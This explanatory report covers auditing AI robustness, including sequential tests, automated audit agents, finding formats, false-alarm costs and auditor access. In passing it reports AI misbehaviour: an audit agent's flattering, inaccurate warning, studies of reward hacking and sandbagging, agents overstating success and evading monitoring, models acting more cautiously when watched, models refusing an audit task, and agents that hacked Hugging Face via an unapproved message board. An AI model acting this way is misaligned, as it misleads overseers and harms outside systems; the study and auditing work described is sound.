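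One of the simple version's two weaknesses is that 63% may be a bad bet. If the group's true accuracy is above about 74%, the evidence shrinks on average, so the test will probably miss a failure mode where the group scores 78%. Zhou and colleagues therefore also try a version that replaces the fixed 63% with an estimate from earlier cases.

The other weakness is that an auditor who is still learning where to look loses most of the stake. Ten successes at the start cut the evidence to 0.06, and it would then take eight straight failures to reach 20 instead of four. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the original stake among many possible starting points, so that some of it remains when the search starts to turn up failures. But bets placed later start with only a small share of the stake, so they have to grow more.

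### Why passing takes longer

To pass the model, the auditor needs evidence against their own hypothesis. The calculation is the same, except that the auditor now bets on a high accuracy, such as 93%.

| | Bet on 63%, to fail the model | Bet on 93%, to pass the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each success multiplies the evidence by | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| Each failure multiplies it by | 2.18 | 0.41 |
| Shortest run that reaches 20 | 4 failures | 27 successes |

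Each success is weak evidence because even a model at the 83% limit usually succeeds. Each failure cancels out about eight successes. A test of the same limit with a fixed number of cases would need only 17 straight successes, at least ten fewer than a test the auditor can stop at any time.

The count also doesn't start until the auditor reaches the budget m. With a budget of 40, the model can pass at case 66 at the earliest. It can fail at any point before that, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing it before case m.

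Suppose two searches test the same dry parts for the first 39 cases and get the same results. From case 40, one search tests only wet parts, while the other continues with dry parts. The auditor's hypothesis is true for the search that switches and false for the other. Because the searches are identical before case 40, any rule that passes the model before then will do so equally often in both. If the rule limits wrong passes to 5%, it can give correct passes before case 40 at most 5% of the time.

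What a pass means therefore depends partly on the budget. Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger m when the risks are high or failures are likely to be rare. It could also match the number of cases a typical user would try.

### What a pass says about the model

A pass shows only that this search hadn't settled on failing groups by the end of its budget. It supports a claim about the whole model only if the search would eventually find any failure mode that exists. For such a search, Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows. Under suitable conditions, an auditor can meet this requirement by sampling at random and training a second model to predict where the first one fails. But the proof doesn't limit how large a budget the search may need, so it gives no assurance about a budget of 40.

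Kaur shows how to calculate how strongly an unsuccessful search for failures suggests that a model is acceptable. If a method finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing is nine times as likely when the model is acceptable. If it finds one in 90% of both, finding nothing is no evidence either way. Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing how often the method finds failures in acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. When a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long.

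### Simulated failures in science questions

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on failures they had created, so they knew the right verdict. They took 448 difficult biology, chemistry and physics questions from the GPQA dataset and simulated whether a model answered each one correctly. The threshold q was 85%. Accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the worst version and 60% to 77% in the mildest, while the other subjects stayed at or above the threshold. Another version had no failure mode. They simulated 100 audits in each setting, with at most 250 cases per audit.

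The adaptive auditor was a program that used the text of the questions and the results so far to learn where the model was likely to fail. It detected the failures much more often than two auditors with fixed plans, one that sampled evenly across the known groups and one that relied on predictions learned from 30 extra cases. The best test combined both improvements, estimating the failure rate and dividing the stake. An auditor given the location of the failure in advance could reach a verdict in 15 to 25 cases.

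The auditors with fixed plans often passed the flawed model. Their verdicts were statistically correct for those particular audits, but a customer who saw only the word "passed" could easily think the model was robust. When there was no failure mode, all the methods usually passed the model, and the adaptive auditors needed more cases to do so. That is a good sign, because an auditor that keeps seeking out the weakest groups should take longer to pass a model.

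The results changed little when the researchers set the budget at 10 or 70 instead of 40. However, chemistry made up 42% of the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the search would find a failure mode near the 5% minimum.

### A real system for reading clinical notes

The second experiment used a system that Kothari, Vossler and colleagues developed with social workers at a public hospital in San Francisco and described in *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*. The system uses a language model to read clinical notes and extract information about patients' social needs, such as housing or substance use. The social workers could spare the developers only an hour every few weeks, and this kind of shortage makes small audits attractive.

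The audit data covered 81 notes and 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons between the model and a human annotator. The model and annotator agreed in 88% of these, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Zhou and colleagues set q at 83%. Overall agreement was above that threshold, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below it.

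Each of the 40 audits had a budget of 40 and at most 400 comparisons. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the category scores, but it came to sample the weak categories more often (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84). The same combined test again detected the problem most often and with the fewest cases, except for an auditor that was given some of the weak categories beforehand. Raising q to 85% gave similar results.

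Some of these failures may come from the labels. When Kothari and colleagues validated the system on 85 notes and 15 kinds of information, pairs of human annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time overall but only 63% of the time on mental health. These figures are rough, because only a tenth of the notes had more than one annotator. Still, some of the errors that left the system below the threshold on mental health in the later audit, at 79%, may be cases on which two trained people would also have disagreed. The weakness in listing patients' contacts looks more genuine, because annotators in the validation study agreed with each other 88% of the time on contacts, but the model agreed with them only 72% of the time.

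### When the guarantee doesn't hold

The 5% limit on wrong verdicts also depends on how the auditor draws the cases. The next case from a sound group must have at least an 83% chance of success, whatever the earlier results. Random draws from the group meet this condition, but consecutive photographs from a morning when the camera was shaking don't. One failure makes the next more likely, and four failures in a row are enough to fail the detector.

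When an auditor writes or generates test cases, nobody may know how common such cases are in real use. A failure might then concern a group that makes up much less than 5% of real inputs. Zhou and colleagues recommend stating the verdict in terms of the process that generated the cases.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show that such a guarantee can fail badly. They studied a related test that monitors forecasting software and raises an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. The test assumes that the order of the error scores carries no information. If that had been true, at most about seven of 135 runs on real data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data that met the assumption, the same program raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs, so the alarms on real data weren't simply due to a bug.

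Han and Qu recommend checking the finished test on data that meet its assumptions and reporting how often it raises a false alarm. The factory could run its audit repeatedly on sharp photographs of dry parts, which it already knows the detector handles well, and count how often the detector fails the audit.

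## What does an automated audit look like, and what should its report say?

After an auditor chooses the conditions and the number of cases, a language model can now do much of the work of running the tests and writing up the results. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, an agent that questions the user about a medical image classifier, tests the classifier and writes a report. The tests are useful, but a striking sentence in one of the reports doesn't match the measurements behind it.

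### An audit of a melanoma classifier

The user gives ModelAuditor a trained classifier and some labelled images similar to its training data. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the experiments, then asks about the task, for example whether one class is rare, whether a miss is worse than a false alarm, and whether anyone will rely on the classifier's confidence scores. It also asks about where the classifier will be used, including the make of the equipment, the lighting, the image compression and the patients.

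Kuhn and Buettner tried it on a melanoma classifier that had achieved state-of-the-art results in a 2020 competition. They told the agent that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. The agent inferred from this that the photographs would vary in zoom, lighting and background, and that compression would damage some of them.

Two instances of the language model then debate which metrics to use. One proposes a set, the other points out omissions, and the main agent mediates until neither objects. In the same way, they choose disturbances from a catalogue of 22 and set the strength of each. In a debate that the paper reproduces, one instance proposed testing JPEG compression at quality levels of 85, 75 and 65, and the other proposed 85, 95 and 100. Lower levels damage the image more. Because the user had mentioned that the images were "roughly the same quality", they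 settled on 85, 90 and 95, which dropped the two harshest tests.

The agent always chose metrics that matched Metrics Reloaded, a published guideline for medical imaging. This result is less impressive because Kuhn and Buettner had put the guideline's rules into the agent's instructions.

ModelAuditor next applies each disturbance at each strength to a sample of the images (10% by default) and recalculates the metrics. It found three weaknesses in the melanoma classifier:

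- Modest changes in brightness cut its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it caught, from 0.59 to 0.47.
- It worked best on centred, slightly enlarged lesions, which are rare in practice.
- It was overconfident. Its expected calibration error was 0.11, which means that its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average.

To check these results, Kuhn and Buettner inspected the training images and found that most showed well-lit, centred lesions with nothing distracting in the background. They then ran the classifier on other hospitals' images, which had off-centre lesions, uneven lighting, and hair, ears or clothing in view. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, fell by more than 15%.

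This supports the agent's general warning. But the new images differed from the training images in several ways at once, so the drop doesn't show how much of the harm came from lighting or from framing. Kuhn and Buettner also chose a classifier that they already knew had failed in practice, so this wasn't a blind test. They didn't try the classifier on smartphone photographs from rural clinics, the use they had described to the agent.

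### The sentence about every third melanoma

ModelAuditor's report contains this warning: "Under typical clinic lighting, this model would miss every third melanoma." The classifier's sensitivity on the unaltered images was 0.59, so it missed 41% of melanomas. At a sensitivity of 0.47, it missed 53%. Neither figure is close to a third, nor is the 12-percentage-point difference between them.

The sentence therefore makes the classifier look better than it is and overstates the effect of lighting. The classifier missed 41 of every 100 melanomas at the original brightness, and changing the brightness added only 12 more misses. ModelAuditor made that change by computer on existing images, and no one measured typical clinic lighting.

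Kuhn and Buettner repeat the one-in-three figure in their own text. Their introduction also describes a melanoma model that might miss a third of malignant lesions under unfamiliar lighting, and cites a different study for it. The figure may have come from there. Someone who had only the warning couldn't discover the mistake. Kuhn and Buettner instruct the agent to include results only where they would significantly help the user, and to list only the important numbers. This keeps the report short, but it can leave out the evidence a reader would need to check it.

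The warning could have given the figures and still been in plain language: "After a modest change in brightness, the classifier missed 53% of the melanomas in the sample, up from 41%." A program could copy both percentages from the results table, so the language model wouldn't have to restate them. The reader also needs the number of melanomas in the sample. If there were 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 53% would be about 43% to 63%.

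### What the retraining recovered

ModelAuditor also suggests ways to alter the training images, such as blurring or recolouring some of them, to make a retrained model more robust. Kuhn and Buettner tested this advice in three medical settings, with four common types of image network in each. They compared it with training on unaltered images and with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of alterations developed for ordinary photographs.

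In the first setting, the task was to detect cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a network's accuracy on cancerous tissue and its accuracy on healthy tissue.

| Network | Familiar hospital, original training | New hospital, original training | New hospital, AutoAugment | New hospital, agent's advice | Share of loss recovered by the advice |
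|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.88 | 87.05 | 91.81 | 95.28 | 70% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.95 | 88.49 | 93.45 | 94.88 | 61% |
| VGG-19 | 98.92 | 95.18 | 96.21 | 96.25 | 29% |
| ViT | 98.28 | 73.76 | 86.39 | 88.44 | 60% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but follows from its figures:

share recovered = (score after retraining − score before) / (score at familiar hospital − score before).

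For ResNet-50, the share of lost performance recovered is 8.23/11.83, or 70%. Kuhn and Buettner write in the abstract that the advice recovers "15–25% of performance lost", but none of the four networks falls in that range, and they never define the figure. It seems to combine the largest gains on two different scales. ViT gained 14.68 percentage points of balanced accuracy, and in the dermatology setting the Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, improved by up to about 24% of its starting value. Neither number is a share of the loss. If this reading is right, the abstract understates the result for lymph nodes.

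In the second setting, the networks were trained on one large collection of chest X-rays and tested on another from different hospitals. The agent's advice raised AUROC by 2.6 to 5.5 points. Two networks recovered more than 100% of the loss, meaning that after retraining they did better on the new X-rays than the original networks had on familiar ones. But the agent's advice beat AutoAugment by only 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

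In the third setting, networks trained on skin images from Vienna classified images from an Australian practice. Following the advice raised AUROC by 0.2 to 4.9 points, while AutoAugment lowered it for three of the four networks. This is the best evidence that choosing alterations to suit the setting matters. However, Kuhn and Buettner needed all the Vienna images for training, so they have no score on familiar images, and nobody can calculate what share of the lost performance the advice recovered.

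They also had a fresh instance of ModelAuditor audit the retrained ViT network for lymph nodes. It reported that the network could now "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". The network had improved, but its balanced accuracy still dropped from 98.11 at a familiar hospital to 88.44 at the new one.

An audit took five to ten minutes on a laptop and cost about $0.50 in language model fees, which is quick and cheap enough to repeat for every new version of a classifier. These figures don't include labelling the images, retraining the network or having a person compare the report with the results table, which the melanoma audit needed.

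### What a finding should record

A finding is a failure mode recorded with its evidence, severity and status. It should contain enough detail for an engineer to reproduce the failure and for a manager to decide how urgent it is.

Audit reports can easily omit necessary details, such as what information the audit tool was given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one language model audits another. The behaviours they looked for included reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. When they gave the auditing model records of the other model's past behaviour, the reward hacking scores rose for all four pairs of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The scores also rose when they gave it only the abstract of a related benchmark. A finding from such a tool should therefore be reported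 with the prompt and any background material, as well as the version number.

This is how the imaginary factory might record a failure of its defect detector under blur. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected inputs | Defective parts in images with a blur radius of 1.2 pixels, especially parts with hairline cracks |
| Test conditions | Detector 3.2 with the line's normal software and reject threshold; 400 known defective parts, most of them from the line's own rejects; simulated blur, equal in all directions, at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 pixels |
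| Metric and acceptance criterion | Share of defective parts rejected; at least 90% at every radius |
| Result, with 95% intervals | At 1.2 pixels: 336 of 400, or 84% (80% to 87%). At 0.9: 364, or 91% (88% to 93%). At 0.6: 376, or 94%. Without blur: 384, or 96%. Hairline cracks at 1.2 pixels: 22 of 40, or 55% (40% to 69%) |
| Severity | High. On a day with this much blur, about eight defective parts would reach customers; the limit is five |
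| How common in use | 5% of October's images, all from the one working day in 20 that followed a lens cleaning |
| Likely cause | The line's software shrinks each image before the model receives it. Without this step, the detector found 368 of the 400 at 1.2 pixels, so shrinking probably accounts for most of the loss |
| Steps to reproduce | Load image set D-400, add blur of 1.2 pixels, run detector 3.2 and count the accepted parts. Expected result: 64 |
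| Tool version | Blur script 1.4, default settings; settings file attached |
| Not tested | Real out-of-focus photographs, smearing from vibration, other lighting, wet parts, false alarms on good parts |
| Status | Open. The quality manager will decide by Friday whether the line may keep running |

The severity figure uses the same assumptions as the pass mark. On a blurred day, the detector would miss 16 of the 100 defective parts and the later check would catch half of those, so eight would reach customers. The report should list severity and frequency separately because a monthly average can hide such days. Here the average would be only 2.3 defective parts a day, well under the limit.

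The entry on test conditions also affects how far to trust the result, because most of the test parts are ones the line had already rejected. The true share at 1.2 pixels is therefore probably below 84%. This bias would make a pass harder to trust, but it doesn't weaken the finding. The result at 0.9 pixels is unresolved anyway, because its interval includes values on both sides of 90%.

The report could also give a one-sentence summary for managers who don't want to read the table: "When images are this blurred, the detector misses about one defective part in six, compared with one in 25 when they are sharp." Readers can check the summary against the detection rates in the results, 84% for blurred images and 96% for sharp ones.

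### Dashboards, audit cards and shared taxonomies

Engineers often work from a dashboard. The factory's dashboard might chart the blur of incoming images and the share of parts rejected each hour, so that somebody notices when the lens slips out of focus again. But the dashboard keeps updating, and next month it may describe a different version of the detector, so the factory also needs to keep a fixed copy of the finding.

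A customer or regulator may care more about how far to trust the audit. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary for this purpose in *Audit Cards*. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. The auditors must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

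Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published evaluation reports on advanced AI models, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was covered minimally and 2 if it was covered thoroughly. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. None stated which changes to the system would make its results out of date. The factory could say this in one sentence: "This result applies until the lens, the detector or the image software changes."

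The scores measure how fully a report describes an audit, so a thorough description of a poor audit would score well. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that readers may be unable to verify a card's contents, and that small teams may not have time to fill one in.

Shared risk taxonomies make findings from different audits easier to compare by giving each type of risk a fixed name and definition. At least 74 exist. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) argues that almost all of them list risks without showing how to test for any. It covers 70 types of risk and adds a method for turning measurements into grades.

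They illustrate it with published results on how often an old version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses that users had entered. It revealed them in none of the trials when simply asked, in 51% after seeing one example of such a leak, and in 84% after seeing three. Thresholds set in advance convert these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The worst severity determines the grade, which is E, the lowest. An average of 45% would have hidden how quickly the model stopped refusing as it saw more examples. Anyone who questions the E can trace it back to the 84%, which wasn't possible with the melanoma warning.

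When a system is graded by its worst result, adding a harsher test can lower its grade but never raise it, so two systems' grades are comparable only if both were given the same tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly address this by also recording whether a problem is isolated or systemic.

The taxonomy by Galdon Clavell and colleagues puts robustness to ordinary changes under "Reliability" and deliberate attacks under "Security and Misuse". If it lists a way for a risk to arise and nobody has a test for it, the record shows an empty slot. The factory could leave empty slots for vibration and lighting, so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a pass. It would have to set its own severity thresholds, because Galdon Clavell and colleagues have run the full process only on privacy and bias, and they publish the thresholds only for their example.

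An automated audit system can produce all of these formats. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write each finding once and produce the public summary, the client's report and the regulator's version from that record. This should also keep the versions from contradicting each other.

### What false alarms cost

An automated auditor can produce findings faster than people can check them, which has become a serious problem for companies that use AI to read the logs of other AI systems. Hall and Thompson tested five language models as auditors of such logs in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They tried to include two newer models, but both refused the task.

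The logs came from a dataset that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had built from agents' attempts at software and research tasks. People had labelled some of the logs for reward hacking and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Hall and Thompson set the auditors so that they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless logs. At this setting, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not carry over to real use, because most of the sandbagging came from models that METR had instructed to do it.

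A 5% error rate sounds low, but its cost depends on how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor catches a share c of bad logs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and a share b of all logs are bad, then

false alarms per real catch = f × (1 − b) / (c × b).

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents overstating their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in a similar share. If 2% of logs are bad, and an auditor flags 98% of the bad logs and 5% of the good ones, it would raise 196 correct alarms and 490 false ones in 10,000 logs. If only one log in 1,000 were bad, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each correct one.

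OpenTools' November 2026 news report on the research, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. At the same error rates, that ratio would correspond to misbehaviour in about 3% of logs. METR's labelled data alone can't reveal the false-alarm problem, because in the part that people had fully reviewed, 1,676 logs showed some labelled behaviour and only 1,014 were harmless. A 5% error rate would therefore produce just 51 false alarms. METR warns against treating these proportions as real-world rates.

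Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't suitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. In the example with 10,000 logs, the auditor flags 6.86% of them. Correcting for the true false-alarm rate of 5% gives the right answer, 2%, but correcting for 6% gives only 0.9%. People therefore have to check a random sample of logs to measure the auditor's error rate in the setting where it will be used.

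The same arithmetic applies to a tool that searches for failures in the factory's detector. Suppose it checks 200 conditions, of which four cause real failures, and it finds all four but wrongly reports 5% of the rest. The engineers get about 14 findings, ten of them false. If each finding takes half a day to investigate, they spend a working week on false findings, and they may start ignoring the tool. Retesting each reported condition on new photographs, with the same 5% false-positive rate, would leave on average half a false finding instead of ten, although it might also discard a real one if the new sample is too small.

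## Who looks for failures, and what must an outside auditor be able to see?

Someone still has to choose the 200 conditions a tool checks and decide which findings are worth half a day's work. The factory's engineers, its internal auditors and an outside firm would choose differently because they know different things about the detector and have different things to lose from a bad result.

### What each reviewer is likely to find and miss

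Engineers are best placed to find a failure early. They know that the line's software shrinks each image, and they can rerun a test within minutes without asking permission. But they tend to test for the problems they had in mind when they built the system. That is probably why CheckList's list of capabilities helped a Microsoft team find new bugs in a product it had already tested thoroughly. Engineers also have launch dates to meet, and a failure that turns up in the last week makes more work for them.

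Internal auditors didn't build the detector, so they have less reason to defend it. They can read the logs, talk to the operators and, if management supports them, delay a launch. That support isn't guaranteed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal auditors may also share the company's assumptions, such as the belief that the factory's reject bin is a complete record of defects.

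An external auditor may have seen the same kind of detector fail at other factories, and customers have more reason to believe a favourable report from someone outside the company. But outsiders depend on what the company tells them, and they won't know that the lens fogs up on cold mornings unless an operator mentions it. If the company pays the auditor, the auditor will probably also want its business next year.

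Auditors who work uninvited avoid that conflict and can choose their own questions. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces algorithm audits to studies of discrimination in which, for example, two testers who differed only in ethnicity approached the same landlord. Such a test works only if the landlord takes both for ordinary applicants, so it helps that the auditors are uninvited. An uninvited auditor of the factory couldn't access the detector, but could buy the factory's parts and check them for cracks.

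It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Engineers can test every new version, and internal auditors can check whether those tests support the claim. An external auditor can repeat a sample of them and add some conditions the company hasn't seen.

### Who writes which document

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a five-stage process in which internal auditors and engineers share the paperwork. They borrowed from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where companies have long kept records of how they handled known risks.

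| Stage | What happens | Main documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors compare the planned use with the company's principles | Ethics review; social impact assessment | Auditors, starting from the product team's requirements |
| Mapping | Auditors find out who built the system and whom it affects | Stakeholder map; interview notes | Auditors |
| Artifact collection | Auditors list the records they need, and the engineers supply them | Checklist; datasheets describing the data; model cards describing the model | Auditors write the checklist, engineers the rest |
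| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Chart of risks by likelihood and severity | Auditors |
| Reflection | Both teams discuss the results | Plan for reducing the risks; summary report | The plan is joint; auditors write the report |

The third stage depends on the people under audit. If the factory's engineers write in the model card that they tested the detector on "representative" images, the auditor still has to look through the image set to find out what it represents. The order of the stages helps, because by then the auditors have interviewed people and have some idea what the records should contain.

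The internal audit process that Raji and colleagues propose tests a system against a company's ethical principles, so a robustness auditor has to add the robustness claim and its pass mark. They illustrated the process with invented products, including a photo booth that reacts to smiles, so the paper doesn't show how well it works under a real deadline. They acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, which is the main argument for bringing in an outside auditor.

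### Whether outside auditors should work inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. That month Anthropic also announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services.

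An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer why a test is missing from last month's report, while an outsider might never learn that the test existed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. In his view, even a million documents don't help an auditor.

But Chiodo opposes embedding evaluators in companies. He expects that evaluators who go to Friday staff drinks will make friends and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law who also directs a consultancy, expects "cultural capture" and thinks companies will choose what to redact for political and commercial reasons. Both have professional experience of the problem and may also have a stake in how companies solve it.

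An auditor's distance from the developer may also make the test more realistic. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. An embedded evaluator with a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Although the factory's detector can't recognise an auditor, its operators may clean the lens before one arrives.

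A company could use both arrangements. A small team of auditors could work on site for a few months and then rotate out, while colleagues who never met the company's staff ran their own tests and wrote the verdict. Nobody seems to have compared this combination with either arrangement alone.

### The dispute over access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deep access in a 2024 paper, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. An auditor with black-box access learns only how the model responds to the inputs they try. White-box access lets them use the model's gradients to search for worst-case inputs, examine its internal computations, and retrain a copy to see whether unwanted behaviour is gone or only hidden. Documents, data and code can show which problems the developers already know about and whether test questions were in the training data.

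Without the weights, auditors can overestimate how well a model resists attacks, as the AutoAttack results showed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data uncovered it, but a team that could only send queries did not. But the paper also cites a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that didn't.

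Companies have reasons to refuse auditors access. Model weights and training methods are trade secrets, and training data may contain personal information. Even ordinary query access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used it to work out a model's properties, extract its training data and train competing models on its answers. Each additional copy of the weights also creates another place from which they could be stolen.

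Auditors can inspect a model without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run white-box methods through a restricted interface, or work in a secure room under contract. The factory's supplier could also keep its training images private by giving the auditor only a short digital fingerprint of each image, to compare with fingerprints of the test images. This would reveal exact copies in the test set, but not copies that someone had cropped or brightened.

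Safeguards like these address the honest reasons for refusing, but a company may also refuse because it expects an audit to find problems, and often nothing stops it. Kun contrasts AI companies with makers of networking equipment, who submit to testing because customers won't buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices, and with car companies, which accept inspections because the law requires them. Neither market nor legal pressure is yet strong enough to make AI companies reliably answer for their products. The factory does have some power over its supplier if it asks for audit rights before signing the purchase contract.

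### How far queries and computing power can replace access

If a company won't open its model, an auditor may be able to make up for it with more queries or a more powerful analysis. Goyal and colleagues measured how far this works. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to play the auditor. It received only what an auditor with a given level of access would see, and learned from examples with known answers. They then varied three resources:

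- **Access.** At the lowest level, the probe saw only the model's answer. At higher levels, it also saw the scores or word probabilities behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its computation), starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data.** This was the number of queries to the model, or of recorded conversations with it.
- **Computing power.** This was the size of the probe, from 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers across the three tasks.

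They ran each combination of access depth and number of queries 64 times and drew curves connecting the combinations that gave equally good audits. If one curve passes through both "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", the auditor can trade one for the other.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, which is

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|.

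The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. The probe received a query and a reported response, and had to determine whether the response belonged to that query or to a different one. Goyal and colleagues made this hard by taking the swapped response from a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. In the third task, the probe classified whether a language model's reply was a lie.

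The table gives the size of the error for the fairness task, where 0.10 means ten percentage points. For the other two tasks it gives AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| More access | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First hidden layer added 0.13; each further layer 0.01 or less |
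| More data | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| A larger probe | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helped, except with the smallest probes | Added at most 0.035 |

More access to the model hardly helps an auditor measure the fairness gap, because the gap is the difference between two groups' average answers, and the auditor can already see the answers. The auditor needs more of them. If half of each group gets a "yes", estimating the gap by simple counting has a typical error of 50 percentage points with two queries per group and 10 points with 50 per group.

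The opposite is true in the second task, because an auditor who sees only a "yes" or "no" can't tell which input produced it, even with more queries. The hidden layer nearest the input was useful, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. An average of 0.69 is still poor, and an auditor who flagged responses on that basis would make many false accusations.

Lie detection falls in between. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the probe reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it reached 0.98. The balance between data and access also varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers.

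The probes were trained on models that researchers had instructed to deceive, and they did much worse on other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on others. On one other kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes scored slightly below chance for two of the models. More data usually worsened results on the unfamiliar kinds of lies, and more access also worsened them on this one. A plausible explanation is that the probes had learned signs of obeying an instruction to lie, which other lies don't share.

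The published curves may overstate or understate what an auditor would achieve. Each point is the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test data, which a real auditor couldn't do without already knowing the answers. But a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources. The small classifiers had only five input features each, and the lies came from a benchmark.

None of the three tasks was a robustness audit, so applying their results to the factory is an inference. The factory's claim is about the share of defects the detector finds under blur. Like the fairness gap, that share is an average over answers the auditor can see, so a large set of labelled parts that the supplier didn't choose would probably help the auditor more than access to the detector's weights. To find the cause of a failure, the auditor would also need the images from before and after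 the line's software shrinks them.

A claim about resistance to attackers is different because the strongest attacks use the model's weights. If the auditor suspects that the supplier is answering with a better model than the one it sold, the second task suggests that more queries alone won't confirm or rule this out. The auditor would do better to run the detector on the factory's own line.

### What METR could and couldn't see

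In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. An outsider would have found it hard to study how the agents behaved and reasoned on that board.

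Goyal and colleagues, who call this the only external investigation, point out that it covered only seven questions agreed in advance and that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. They could study what the agents had done but couldn't change the circumstances to see whether the model would do it again. That would severely limit a robustness audit, because the auditor's basic method is to change a condition and measure the result.

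OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful in any audit report because readers otherwise can't tell a harmless redaction from a serious one, but it can't cover information the investigators never saw.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should also examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months. No law required OpenAI to allow even the six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in didn't trigger California's reporting rules, which cover a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic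 risk. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asks for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

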